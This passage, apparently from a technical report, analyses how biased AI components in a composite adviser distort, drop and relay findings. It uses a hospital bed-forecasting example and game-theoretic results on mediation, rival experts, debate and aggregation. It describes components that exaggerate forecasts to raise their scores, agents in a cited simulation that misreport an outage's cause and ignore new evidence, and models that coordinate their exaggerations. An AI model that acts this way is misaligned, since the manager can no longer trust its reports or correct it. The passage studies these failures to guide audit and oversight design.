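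The advantage of delegation also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* finds that when a principal can only say yes or no and has no information of her own, asking for advice leads to the same outcome as delegating. If the hospital manager only had to decide whether to open a single surge ward, the manager would gain nothing by delegating. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds another exception, in which advice passed through an intermediary with the opposite bias can be better than delegation for some degrees of conflict.

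The largest reservation for composite advisers is that Dessein compares delegation with strategically vague advice, and the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* were not vague. If the hospital's forecaster behaves as they did and the manager knows b, she loses almost nothing by keeping the decision, but still loses 0.0144 by delegating it. If she doesn't know b, following the advice and delegating the decision lead to the same loss at first. But if she receives the reports and decides herself, she can compare them with the number of beds patients needed, estimate b and begin to correct for it.

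## Estimating what is lost or altered as findings pass between components

In the hospital's full system, the manager reads only the report writer's version of the forecast. She can estimate the total error of this chain using data from past weeks, but she can't tell which component caused it. How the error grows with each hand-off depends on whether the components alter findings or drop them.

### Altered findings

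Suppose patients will need 50 of the 100 beds, so θ = 0.50. A forecaster with a bias of +0.12 reports 0.62. An intermediary with the same bias treats 0.62 as the truth, adds its own 0.12 and reports 0.74 to the manager, who opens 24 beds too many instead of 12. Her loss quadruples, from 0.0144 to 0.0576. In general, n steps with a bias of b each produce an error of nb and a loss of n²b². Independent random errors grow more slowly because some of them cancel, so two steps only double the loss.

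Opposite biases also partly cancel. If the intermediary has the cost component's bias of −0.08, the manager hears 0.54 and loses 0.0016. This loss is small only because both components are biased, so a developer who corrected the intermediary but not the forecaster would raise the manager's loss ninefold.

Biases add up only if each component treats its input as unbiased. An intermediary that accounts for the forecaster's bias and scores highest by reporting θ + 0.12 would leave the 0.62 unchanged, because the forecaster has already made that adjustment. An auditor should therefore record the gap between what each component receives and what it passes on, rather than just adding up the biases in the inventory.

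### Dropped findings

A manager who knows the size of a shift can subtract it, but no later component can restore a finding from a report that omits it. Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let X be the forecaster's report and Y the version that reaches the manager. If Y depends on θ only through X, then

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(θ; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the forecaster reports only that patients will need more than 26 beds, the report writer can turn this into "67 beds", but the precise figure contains no more information about demand than the vague one did. The limit no longer applies if the report writer has a fresh source, such as its own access to the admissions data.

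Losses compound with each hand-off. If each of three hand-offs keeps a finding with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the finding reaches the manager with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. A report that starts with ten such findings arrives complete only about 4% of the time.

Selective omissions distort advice, while random ones make it less informed but don't necessarily push it in one direction. Suppose a system starts with equal numbers of findings for and against opening more beds, and each hand-off keeps 98% of the findings in favour and 82% of those against. After three hand-offs, 94% of the findings in favour survive and 55% of those against, so the manager reads a report in which 63% of the findings favour more beds. An auditor who measured only the overall survival rate, which is 90% at the first hand-off, would miss this shift.

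She can measure both rates by planting findings at the start of the chain and counting how many reach the end of each step. With 100 planted findings and a true survival rate of 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points for one hand-off. If she cubes that estimate to predict survival over three similar hand-offs, the standard error grows to about 7 points, so it is better to count at the end of the chain as well.

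### Intermediaries with their own objectives

Both calculations treat each component's behaviour as fixed, but a forecaster that learns how the report writer handles its messages may change what it reports. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's one-sender model to chains in which every intermediary has its own bias. It distinguishes pure strategies, in which a component always responds to a given message in the same way, from mixed strategies, in which it sometimes chooses its response at random.

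With pure strategies, an intermediary cannot improve the information that reaches the receiver, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference. *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives the condition for a message to get through. Every intermediary, knowing only what the message reveals, must prefer the action that follows from passing it on to the action that follows from any other message.

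In the forecaster's two-interval equilibrium, the manager opens 13 beds after one message and 63 after the other. When the forecaster sends the lower message, patients will need 13 beds on average, so an intermediary prefers 13 to 63 as long as its bias is below 25 beds, half the distance between the two actions. After the higher message, it prefers 63 to 13 as long as its bias is above −25 beds. The cost component has a bias of −8 beds, so as an intermediary it would pass on both messages unchanged. An intermediary with a bias of +30 beds would always send the higher message, so the manager would learn to ignore it and would open 50 beds every week.

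Here, a second component with a bias of +0.12 leaves the manager's loss at 0.0352, so the biases do not add. If two components each shift the number instead, her uncorrected loss rises to 0.0576. Adding the biases gives a better first estimate when components shift their numbers, as the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did, and the equilibrium gives a better one when components learn alongside a receiver that adapts.

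### How a biased or noisy intermediary can help

Ambrus and colleagues show that the results for pure strategies all fail when intermediaries use mixed strategies. An intermediary that sometimes garbles a message can then leave the receiver better informed. Their formulas give an example for the hospital, in which the forecaster's bias is +0.30, too large for direct communication to convey anything. Without an intermediary, the manager would open 50 beds every week and lose 0.0833. The example then adds an intermediary with a bias of −0.133, or about 13 beds too few.

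1. The forecaster sends "low" when patients need fewer than 13 beds and "high" otherwise.
2. The intermediary passes on every "low". It passes on "high" 87% of the time and changes it to "low" the other 13%.
3. The manager knows that some of the "low" messages began as "high", so she opens 30 beds after "low". She opens 57 after "high".

The manager's loss falls to 0.0700. The garbling helps because it makes sending "low" less damaging to the forecaster's score. When patients need 13 beds, the forecaster scores highest if the manager opens 43, which is halfway between 30 and 57, so either message serves it equally well. If the intermediary passed on everything unchanged, the manager would open only 7 beds after "low". The forecaster would then send "high" in nearly every week, and the messages would soon carry no information. The data-processing inequality still holds, since the manager learns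 less than the intermediary does, but she gains because the forecaster reveals more than it would without the garbling.

A neutral mediator can achieve the same thing by deliberately adding noise. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that a mediator who only relays or censors one informed party's messages adds nothing, because the sender could do that without help. Noise weakens the link between the sender's message and the receiver's response, so the sender loses less by being honest. The paper also proves that, for a bias of b, no mediator can reduce the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3. At a bias of 0.30 that is 0.0700, so the intermediary in the example does as well as the best neutral mediator. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that, for any bias in the parties' preferences, some biased mediator does as well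 as the best neutral one.

*A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* finds that, in a version of the model with discrete states, an intermediary biased in the same direction as the sender can also help, but only if direct communication already conveys some information.

The benefit is modest, however. Goltsman and colleagues also prove that, for biases up to 0.5, no rule to which the receiver can commit is better than letting the sender decide up to a ceiling of 1 − b, which is 88 beds for the hospital's forecaster. Their formulas give these losses for the manager:

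| Forecaster's bias | Direct communication | Best mediator | Forecaster decides, up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |

At the forecaster's actual bias of 0.12, even the best mediator reduces the loss by less than 0.0001. The ceiling is better in every row, so a manager who can commit to it has little reason to look for a helpful mediator.

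In an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim, mediated cheap talk led senders to reveal more and raised the receiver's payoff, according to *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019). It is less clear why an intermediary would randomise at exactly the right rate, since either message gives it the same score. Ambrus and colleagues reply that it need not randomise at all. If the others are slightly unsure of its bias, an intermediary that follows a fixed rule can look random to them, and the outcome is nearly the same as if it had randomised.

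That answer still requires a sender that anticipates the garbling. A forecaster that has stopped learning, or that never receives feedback on what happens after its report, will not reveal more when the report writer is unreliable, so noise at that hand-off only loses information. Developers can cite these theorems to defend an inaccurate summariser only if they can show that the components before it report more because of it.

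### Which intermediary is decisive

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) replaces cheap talk with Bayesian persuasion, so every component in the chain commits to its reporting rule in advance. Each component knows the rules of those before it and can only pass on or conceal what it receives. Components that have stopped learning nearly fit this model, though their rules may not account for the other components.

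Mahzoon proves that one can always describe the outcome as if the original sender did all the concealing and every intermediary passed on everything it received. The intermediaries still affect the result, because the sender must choose a report that none of them would gain by garbling. When the receiver has only two possible actions, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information gets through. Their order matters here, because intermediaries early in the chain must respect the preferences of a pivotal one closer to the receiver. A receiver who can choose one intermediary to add at the end of the chain can therefore make it pivotal and get better information.

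Suppose the manager only has to decide whether to open a surge ward, which patients need in 30% of weeks. She opens it if the chance of need is at least 50%. A forecaster that gains whenever the ward opens does best by recommending it in every week of need and in as many other weeks as it can while keeping the chance of need, given a recommendation, at 50%. It therefore recommends opening in 60% of weeks, half of them weeks when the ward isn't needed. The manager makes the wrong decision in 30% of all weeks, as often as if she never opened the ward.

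The manager now adds a final reviewer that favours opening only when the chance of need is at least 70%. It would withhold the forecaster's usual recommendation, which signals a lower chance than that. To get any recommendation through, the forecaster must recommend opening less often, in about 43% of weeks, and 70% of those recommendations are right. The manager's wrong decisions fall to about 13% of weeks. A reviewer with her own threshold of 50% would have forwarded the original recommendation, so the most useful final reviewer is stricter than she is. But if the reviewer's preferences are too strongly opposed to the forecaster's, no information reaches her.

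The report writer, the last component in the hospital's system, is scored on whether the manager accepts the advice, so its score gives it no reason to leave out weak evidence that she would welcome. If the hospital can specify only one component itself, Mahzoon's result is a good argument for choosing the report writer.

Adding an intermediary can also change how earlier ones behave. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, find that a single mediator never benefits the original sender, but that the sender can do better with two mediators than with one. The first mediator may pass on information it would otherwise garble, because garbling it would lead the second to garble even more. Where components adapt to one another, an auditor therefore has to test each hand-off with the whole chain in place.

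### A chain of language models that lost the cause

In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026), Rohit Krishnan examined hand-offs between language models in a simulated company. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. After an outage at an important customer, they exchanged messages and updated official records. Evidence about the outage arrived over several rounds, and all five agents could see the decisive evidence from around the fifth round.

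The cause included a decision to hold an approval. The finance agent wrote of "release timing" and did not mention the decision. The engineering agent worked from that line and described a sequence of releases, without mentioning the hold. The operations agent read that description and changed the work order to "monitoring". By the sixth round, the company's record no longer contained the cause. The billing system showed a stopped service clock, although the outage had lasted long enough to require the company to open a credit and a review.

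Each agent had recast the cause to fit its own function. Multiplying survival rates describes this loss. All five agents then received the decisive evidence, but they wrote five more reports and kept the old account. The data-processing inequality cannot explain this, because the evidence was a fresh source. A single agent that worked through the same scenario from the same random seeds did not drift.

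Krishnan does not say how many runs he did, so his experiment cannot provide a survival rate for a calculation like the one above. He also adjusted the scenario until the drift appeared, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is. The drift did not appear in versions where every agent could read the same lasting memo, where the raw evidence was visible early, or where the prompts told agents to read carefully and revise outdated explanations. He treated these conditions as flaws in the test. They are also possible remedies for someone building an adviser, although he did not test them separately.

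### When to give components context

An orchestrator also sends information to its workers, and when it does so can affect what they report. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, model two regional managers who report to each other through an AI assistant and then choose their own actions. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less, and the assistant knows how large the adjustment should be. Some managers privately favour a weaker response than the firm does, so when the right adjustment is small, they would prefer to move in the opposite direction.

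In one example, the scale of the adjustment ranges from 0 to 2, and such a manager's preferred scale is 1 lower than the firm's. The assistant discloses only whether the scale is in the lower half, which averages 0.5, or the upper half, which averages 1.5. The manager's benefit from an honest report is proportional to the average scale multiplied by the manager's preferred scale. This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25 in the lower half and 1.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.75 in the upper half. A manager who hears "lower half" before reporting therefore gains by lying about local conditions. A manager who must report first expects the average of the two, +0.25, and tells the truth. In this setting, early disclosure supports honest reports only if the gap between the manager's and the firm's preferred scales is at most 0.5, while later disclosure supports them up to a gap of 1.25.

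Early context can help. When the managers agreed with the firm about the direction of the adjustment, full disclosure at the start reduced the firm's loss by about 3.3% in one comparison, and the best selective disclosure improved on that by only 0.07%. The model also differs from the hospital case, where the components give advice but do not act on it themselves.

It still supports an easy precaution. The orchestrator can ask the cost component for its findings before mentioning that the finance office hopes to open fewer than 50 beds, then share that target, ask for a revised report and keep both versions. The initial instructions can leave out the target but still need to define the task clearly, because Anthropic's subagents duplicated work when their instructions were too brief.

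### What to require at each hand-off

An auditor should first require that every finding keeps its original wording, number and source, and that the manager can open them from the final report. In the hospital, a record of the hand-off to the report writer might look like this:

| Finding | Original | Version sent to the manager | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients will need 55 beds, range 52 to 58 | "About 60 beds" | Raised by 5, range removed |
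| 2 | A neighbouring hospital has 15 free beds | None | Omitted |
| 3 | Opening more than 58 beds would postpone operations | "Some effect on other services" | Threshold removed |

The report writer should not be the only source for the last column, because there is little reason to trust its account of what it left out if nobody can check it. If each finding has a number, an ordinary program can compare the findings that went in with those that came out and mark every omission. The program won't catch the weaker wording of the third finding, so a person still has to read some of the originals. A sample is often enough to expose a regular fault. If the report writer drops or weakens something important in one report out of ten, a random sample of 20 reports has about an 88% chance of including at least one such report.

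For the most important findings, a second route to the manager is worth the extra reading. In an example from Ambrus and colleagues, two intermediaries are each too biased to relay the sender's message faithfully alone. If the sender gives the message to both and the receiver can compare their versions, faithful relaying becomes an equilibrium, because the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts both intermediaries. This works only if the intermediaries do not coordinate their changes. Arieli and colleagues cite a related result by Laclau and colleagues, in which two separate paths that carry messages both ways let the sender check what arrived and resend the message. The hospital could do something similar by sending the forecaster's number straight to the manager and returning the draft report to the forecaster for correction.

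The record should also include what context each component had when it reported and how it responded to new evidence. Logging only that a component received a finding is not enough, because Krishnan's agents had access to the decisive facts and did not change their conclusions. Each component should have to state whether the new finding changes its conclusion, and an auditor should compare that statement with the next version of the report.

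## Deciding whether to set components against each other

A designer can try to use one component's bias to counter another's. In the hospital's system, the forecaster scores higher when the manager opens extra beds, and the cost component scores higher when she opens fewer. If both report to her directly, each can raise its score by exposing the other's distortions. At best, she would get good advice even though nobody has managed to align the components with her goals. Whether she does depends on the order in which the components report, what each can show her, and whether they respond to each other at all.

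### Two experts on one number

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. They proved that consulting both always helps when the experts are biased in opposite directions and never helps when they are biased in the same direction.

For example, suppose the hospital's forecaster reports a number of beds first, and the cost component then receives the report and may object. The manager opens the number the forecaster reports unless the cost component recommends at least 16 fewer beds, which is twice its bias. In that case, she opens the number the cost component recommends.

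Suppose patients need 55 beds, the forecaster scores highest at 67, and the cost component scores highest at 47. If the forecaster reports 55, the cost component can ask for 39 at most. It gains nothing by objecting, because 39 and 55 are both 8 beds away from 47. If the forecaster reports 67 instead, the cost component can ask for 47 and get it. The forecaster then ends up 20 beds below its best number, compared with 12 if it had honestly reported 55.

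This threat fails when demand is very low, because the cost component cannot recommend fewer than zero beds. In those weeks the forecaster can report only that patients need fewer than 16 beds, and the manager opens 8. Her expected loss across all weeks is 0.16³/12, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.0352 when she consults the forecaster alone and 0.0263 when she consults the cost component alone. Krishna and Morgan proved that two experts speaking in turn can never reveal everything in equilibrium, but that a longer debate can reveal everything if it allows rebuttal and the experts are biased in opposite directions.

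If a second forecaster with a bias of +0.08 replaces the cost component, it gains nothing by objecting when the first forecaster reports 67. Its score is highest at 63, which is closer to 67 than to the true 55.

The example also shows that the arrangement is fragile, because a small forecasting error can produce a larger error in the opposite direction. If the forecaster reports 60 beds by mistake when patients need 55, the cost component requests 44, which is 11 too few.

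Simultaneous reports have a related weakness. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that two experts can reveal everything in equilibrium if their biases add up to no more than half the width of the range of possible states. The hospital easily meets this condition, since the biases add up to 20 beds and half the range is 50. But suppose the forecaster reports 67 and the cost component reports 55. The manager cannot tell which of them lied, so to make sure that neither gains by lying, she must open at most 51 beds or at least 79. Most managers would open about 60, and then either component would have gained by lying. A stricter version of the model also requires that the receiver's beliefs change only slightly when the reports differ slightly. If the state is two-dimensional and the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, full revelation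 then becomes impossible, even with very small biases, unless the biases point in the same direction.

### Questions with more than one part

Opposed experts are more useful when the decision has several parts. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that with more than one expert and more than one dimension to the decision, full disclosure of what the experts know is generically possible, however large the conflict of interest. The decision-maker relies on each expert only for the part of the question where their interests coincide.

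Suppose the manager must choose both the number of surge beds and the number of nurses to call in, and being off by one nurse is as bad for her as being off by one bed. Patients need 55 beds and 30 nurses. The forecaster scores highest with 12 more beds and 6 more nurses than patients need, and the cost component scores highest with 8 fewer of each.

She asks the forecaster only for the total number of beds and nurses, which is 85, and the cost component only for twice the number of beds plus the number of nurses, which is 140. Subtracting the first from the second gives 55 beds, which leaves 30 nurses. If the forecaster adds 3 to its total, she opens 52 beds and calls in 36 nurses. The number of nurses is then closer to the forecaster's target, but the number of beds is further from it, and the sum of the squared gaps rises from 180 to 225. Subtracting 3 also raises the sum to 225. Misreporting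 doesn't help the cost component either. Each component can move the decision only at right angles to its own bias, so it can't bring the decision closer to its target.

The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, as they always do when the question is a single number. It also requires the manager to know the direction of each bias. Suppose the forecaster actually favours 12 more beds and no extra nurses, but the manager keeps asking the same two questions. If both components adapt to her method, they settle on reports that lead her to open 43 beds and call in 18 nurses, 12 too few of each. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study receivers who are unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases, as buyers of AI components usually are.

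Limits on the available options cause another problem. Ambrus and Takahashi describe a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst favours education and the other favours the military, so she relies on each for advice about the item the other favours. If spending cannot be negative, a false report and an honest one can together imply spending more than the whole budget, and she needs a response that deters both analysts from reporting falsely. When their biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no such response exists.

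### Rivals that commit in advance

The models so far use cheap talk. Rivalry can have a stronger effect when components commit to their reporting rules, as in Bayesian persuasion.

In the surge ward example, the manager opens the ward if the chance that it will be needed is at least 50%. A forecaster that always gains from opening it leads her to the wrong decision in 30% of weeks. The adviser could also include a second component that has the same data and the same freedom to report, but always gains when the ward stays closed.

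If the reports leave her thinking that the chance of need is 80% in each of 100 weeks, she opens the ward in all of them. The new component can confirm the need in 61 of the 80 weeks when patients need the ward. Patients need it in 19 of the other 39 weeks, so the chance of need in those weeks is just below 50% and she keeps the ward closed. If the reports instead leave her at 20%, the forecaster can rule out need in 60 of the 80 weeks when patients don't need the ward. This raises the chance to 50% in the other 40 weeks, which is enough for her to open it. Whenever she is unsure, one of the two components gains by telling her more, so in equilibrium she learns the truth every week.

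The best-known results on competing persuaders rely on each one being able to add to what the other has revealed but not take it back. Whether a component can add information depends on what it is able to report. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that, in general, competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. They identify a condition on the signals available to each sender under which competing senders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. In the hospital, a rival that has no admissions data, or that may send only a one-line summary, might be unable to add the information that would correct the forecaster. A designer who wants rivalry should therefore give both components the same data and enough room to present it.

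People behave roughly as the theory predicts, at least in the laboratory. Wu and Ye's experiment, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a lone sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two competing senders together revealed more than the lone sender, and the first of them used noisy signals less often than the lone sender did.

### The weighted-sum condition

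Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this line of work to AI models. Their user talks to several models, each with its own utility function, and none of them need be well aligned with her. They assume that some weighted sum of the models' utilities comes close to her own. Write u(a, θ) for the user's utility from action a in state θ, and Uᵢ(a, θ) for model i's. There must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

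|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the group of components as a whole is from the user's objective. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the commercial preferences cancel out when the models' objectives are averaged, leaving the doctor's own objective.

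The hospital's two components meet the condition exactly. The manager's utility is −(a − θ)², and a component with bias b has utility −(a − θ − b)². Expanding the squares gives

Σ wᵢUᵢ = −(a − θ)² + 2(a − θ)Σ wᵢbᵢ − Σ wᵢbᵢ².

With a weight of 0.4 on the forecaster and 0.6 on the cost component, the middle term is zero because 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0. The last term is a constant, 0.0096, so the weighted sum is the manager's own utility minus 0.0096, and ε is zero. If both biases were positive, any weights would leave a positive bias, so ε could not be zero.

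Nobody has to know these weights or apply them to the reports, because they appear only in the proof. For the paper's first main result, the proof supposes that the models are in equilibrium and that any one of them could switch to the answers a perfectly aligned model would give. In equilibrium, no model would gain by switching. If the user would make the same decisions whichever model switched, one can add up these comparisons using the weights. It follows that the models' weighted utility is at least as high in equilibrium as it would be with aligned answers. That weighted utility is within ε of the user's own, so her utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned model. The condition that her decisions be the same whichever model switches holds whenever an aligned model's answers would be enough for her to learn the best action, because she would then take that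 action whichever model gave them.

Another of the three main results covers a user who doesn't respond strategically. She honestly states how good she expects each action to be, then chooses one at random, favouring better actions to a degree set by a parameter λ. The theorem also assumes that her information and the models' are substitutes (roughly, learning one makes the other less valuable). Her utility then comes close to the best possible, but the stated bound can require an enormous number of rounds of conversation. For a yes-or-no decision with utilities between 0 and 1, λ = 10 and a 1% chance that the conversation fails to converge, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most about 0.15 takes roughly 10²⁶ rounds, even with ε at zero. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

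In the remaining result, which is the most practical, the user evaluates all the models and then relies only on the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, her payoff is again within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her, and the theorem needs no further assumption about how information is distributed. If she were doing worse, any model could win her over by offering aligned answers, and the weights guarantee that at least one would gain by doing so. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion when the receiver picks a single sender and the senders are even slightly uncertain about one another's preferences. Collina and colleagues point out that this earlier result assumes any given sender has some chance of being perfectly aligned, an assumption their own condition does not need.

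In the bed example, the manager can get honest advice without rivalry between the components if they can commit to how they will report. Vague advice increases a component's own loss as well as the manager's, so each component does best by committing to full honesty, even when it is the only component or all the biases have the same sign. The advice can therefore be good even when the weighted-sum condition fails.

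Rivalry makes a difference in decisions like the surge ward, where a lone component gains by committing to partial honesty. Collina and colleagues give a courtroom example that shows both how rivalry can help and how it can fail. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge earns 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor earns 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and nothing for an acquittal, and a defence lawyer's payoffs mirror these. The judge's utility is the sum of the other two. If each lawyer takes the other into account, the theorem guarantees her the full 2. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, while the defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge hears both lawyers but then earns only 5/3 on average.

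### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted sums of imperfect models come close to a target set of preferences. For ethical judgements, they used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini scored each scenario in the role of an ordinary person, and these scores stood in for the user's utility. They had another model rephrase the prompt in 100 ways and used each version as a separate, slightly misaligned adviser. For films, they used the average human ratings in the MovieLens dataset as the target and 100 versions of a film-viewer prompt as the advisers.

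They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 advisers, the best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. The typical error was therefore roughly 31% and 50% lower, respectively. The pattern was similar when the advisers had distinct personas, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

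They also used real survey answers from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research surveys, with nine language models as the advisers. For each of four survey topics, they sampled 50 people and tried to reproduce each person's answers. The best non-negative combination of models consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

These tests support the idea that combining a group's members can produce a better match than any single member, but they measure average error, whereas the theorems require a bound that holds for every action and state. A combination that fits well on average may still have large errors in the cases that matter most. The ETHICS test was also easy, because the same model played both the user and all the advisers.

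A separate simulation examined the equilibria, using small tables of utilities with up to six advisers. Each adviser chose which action to recommend in each state, and the user picked the adviser who served her best. The others then revised their offers for as long as doing so raised their own utility. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually higher. In most cases, adding a second adviser increased it significantly. The advisers were rows of numbers that a program optimised, so the simulation does not show that language models would compete in this way.

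### Whether components behave like rivals

The theorems assume that each component commits to a way of answering, and that the user knows it and responds well to it. Commitment is plausible while a model's weights stay fixed, but Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may better describe agents that change over time. They also acknowledge that an equilibrium is computationally hard to find, and that they assume the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears, which is a lot to expect of a hospital manager reading two reports before a shift.

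In a composite adviser, the assumption most likely to fail is that the components take their rivals into account when choosing answers. A forecaster trained before the cost component was added has had no chance to learn that exaggeration will provoke an objection, so it resembles the lawyers who ignore each other. Competition could still change the forecaster if hospitals compare forecasters and drop the ones that mislead them, which puts pressure on its supplier, or if it is trained further alongside the cost component. Before relying on rivalry, an auditor should identify which of these processes is operating and how often it changes the component.

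Without such a process, two reports with fixed biases can still help the manager. If the components shift their numbers as the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did, she reads 67 and 47 when patients need 55. If she knows only that the biases run in opposite directions, she can infer that the true number lies between the two. But if the biases were +12 and +5, she would read 67 and 60, and the true number would be below both. She cannot distinguish these cases from the reports alone, so she needs outside evidence about the direction of each bias, such as the results of past weeks.

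Sharing one adviser among many users weakens the case further. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users with different objectives. If providers can tailor their models to each user, competition protects every user under a condition similar to the original one. But if each provider must offer everyone the same model, users learn nothing useful in some equilibria, because a provider may withhold information to avoid the decisions some users would make with it. A hospital group that gives one standard adviser to managers with different priorities should not assume that the single-user result holds.

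### Shared errors and collusion

Adding more components helps only if their errors differ. Collina and colleagues prove that a large enough group will meet the weighted-sum condition if each model's utility is an independent draw that matches the user's on average. By their formula, with 101 possible numbers of beds to open, 101 possible levels of demand, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the hospital would need about 2,600 independent components. It would need far fewer if it deliberately paired two components with opposite biases.

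The advisers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of the advisers did worse than the best single one. If their errors had been independent and centred on the human ratings, averaging 100 advisers would have removed nearly all of the error. The advisers evidently shared much of their error, which is unsurprising because they were all one model given similar prompts. A developer therefore cannot create real rivals just by rewording a prompt. Models from different suppliers may share less error, but they probably learn from much of the same text, so the hospital should measure how much their errors overlap before relying on their independence.

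Averaging forecasts reduces error much less when the components' errors overlap. If five forecasters each have a random error of 10 beds and the errors are independent, their average has an error of about 4.5 beds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 7.7 beds, and adding more such forecasters would not bring it below 7.1. The manager can estimate the correlation from past weeks by subtracting each component's average error from its weekly errors and checking whether the remaining errors rise and fall together.

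Components can also coordinate their distortions. Suppose the manager consults two forecasters at the same time, with biases of +0.12 and +0.08, and opens only as many beds as the lower forecast. Ambrus and Takahashi use a rule of this kind to show that experts with biases in the same direction can reveal everything they know. If one forecaster is truthful, the other can't raise the lower forecast, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But if both add 8 beds, both score higher and neither has a reason to stop. They don't need to agree on this, since two models trained on similar rewards could learn the same exaggeration separately.

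Opposite biases give better protection. When the weighted-sum condition holds exactly, anything that harms the manager lowers the weighted total of the components' scores, so at least one component with a positive weight must score lower. All of them can gain at her expense only if something compensates that component. A common owner could do so, because it cares about the total. If one supplier sold the hospital both components and valued their scores equally, it would do best with a number 2 beds above what patients need (half of +12 plus half of −8), a much smaller bias than either component has alone. The result depends on the owner's weights, though, and a supplier that also rents out beds would be unlikely to weight the two equally.

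The hospital can reduce these risks by buying the two components from different suppliers, having each report before it sees the other's answer, and giving them separate memories. These precautions conflict with the sequential arrangement in which the cost component responds to the forecaster. One compromise is to collect both reports separately, then allow objections, and keep the original reports so that the manager can see which component changed its answer.

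### Debate as designed rivalry

The rivalries above rely on biases the components already have. AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead gives the components new, directly opposed objectives. Two models take turns arguing about a claim, each trying only to win, and a human judge then picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will be the best strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

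For the hospital, one model could argue that patients will need more than 60 beds and the other that they won't. Neither model's reward would depend on how many beds the manager opens. But a bias from earlier training may persist despite the new instructions. Since honesty prompts made little difference in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a developer should probably train the models on the new objective, not just describe it in a prompt.

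The reward for winning a debate has the same weakness as the report writer's reward for acceptance, because both depend on what the manager believes. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing false claims. This helps if the opponent can recognise that a claim is false and show why in the time available, and if the judge can follow the explanation. If one model's answer is that no other hospital has spare capacity, its opponent can point to the neighbouring hospital's fifteen free beds, and the manager can confirm this with a phone call. She can check much less of a long argument about how the current flu strain compares with one from nine years ago, and the more fluent side may win.

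Collina and colleagues describe theoretical work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras on which problems give an honest debater a winning strategy that needs only limited computation and a limited number of human judgements. Such results show what an honest debater could achieve, but only experiments can show how often actual judges reach the truth.

An example shows why those experiments should measure how often the manager can check the disputed point. Suppose a manager with a single adviser answers 75% of such questions correctly. In a debate, she is right 95% of the time when she can check the disputed point and 50% of the time when she cannot. Debate then beats the single adviser only if she can check the disputed point in more than 56% of disputes. If the false side is more persuasive in the remaining disputes, so that she is right in only 30% of them, the threshold rises to 69%.

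The hospital can estimate these rates with questions from past weeks whose answers it already knows. Managers who have not seen the outcomes would judge some questions after a debate and others after a single report, and an auditor would note which disputes depended on a fact the manager could check. If debate helps only with those disputes, the hospital can reserve it for them.

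## Choosing the rule that combines the components' reports

Aggregation rules differ in how much a component can gain by misreporting. To compare them, suppose the hospital adds a trend model, a statistical program that extrapolates past admissions and has no bias. Patients will need 50 of the 100 beds next week. The forecaster scores highest if the manager opens 62, the cost component if she opens 42 and the trend model if she opens 50.

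### Means and medians

If each component reports the number at which it scores highest, the mean is 51.3 beds. But the forecaster can move the mean to 62 by reporting 94 instead. Dietrich and List explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) that averaging lets anyone who finds the average too high or too low shift it this way.

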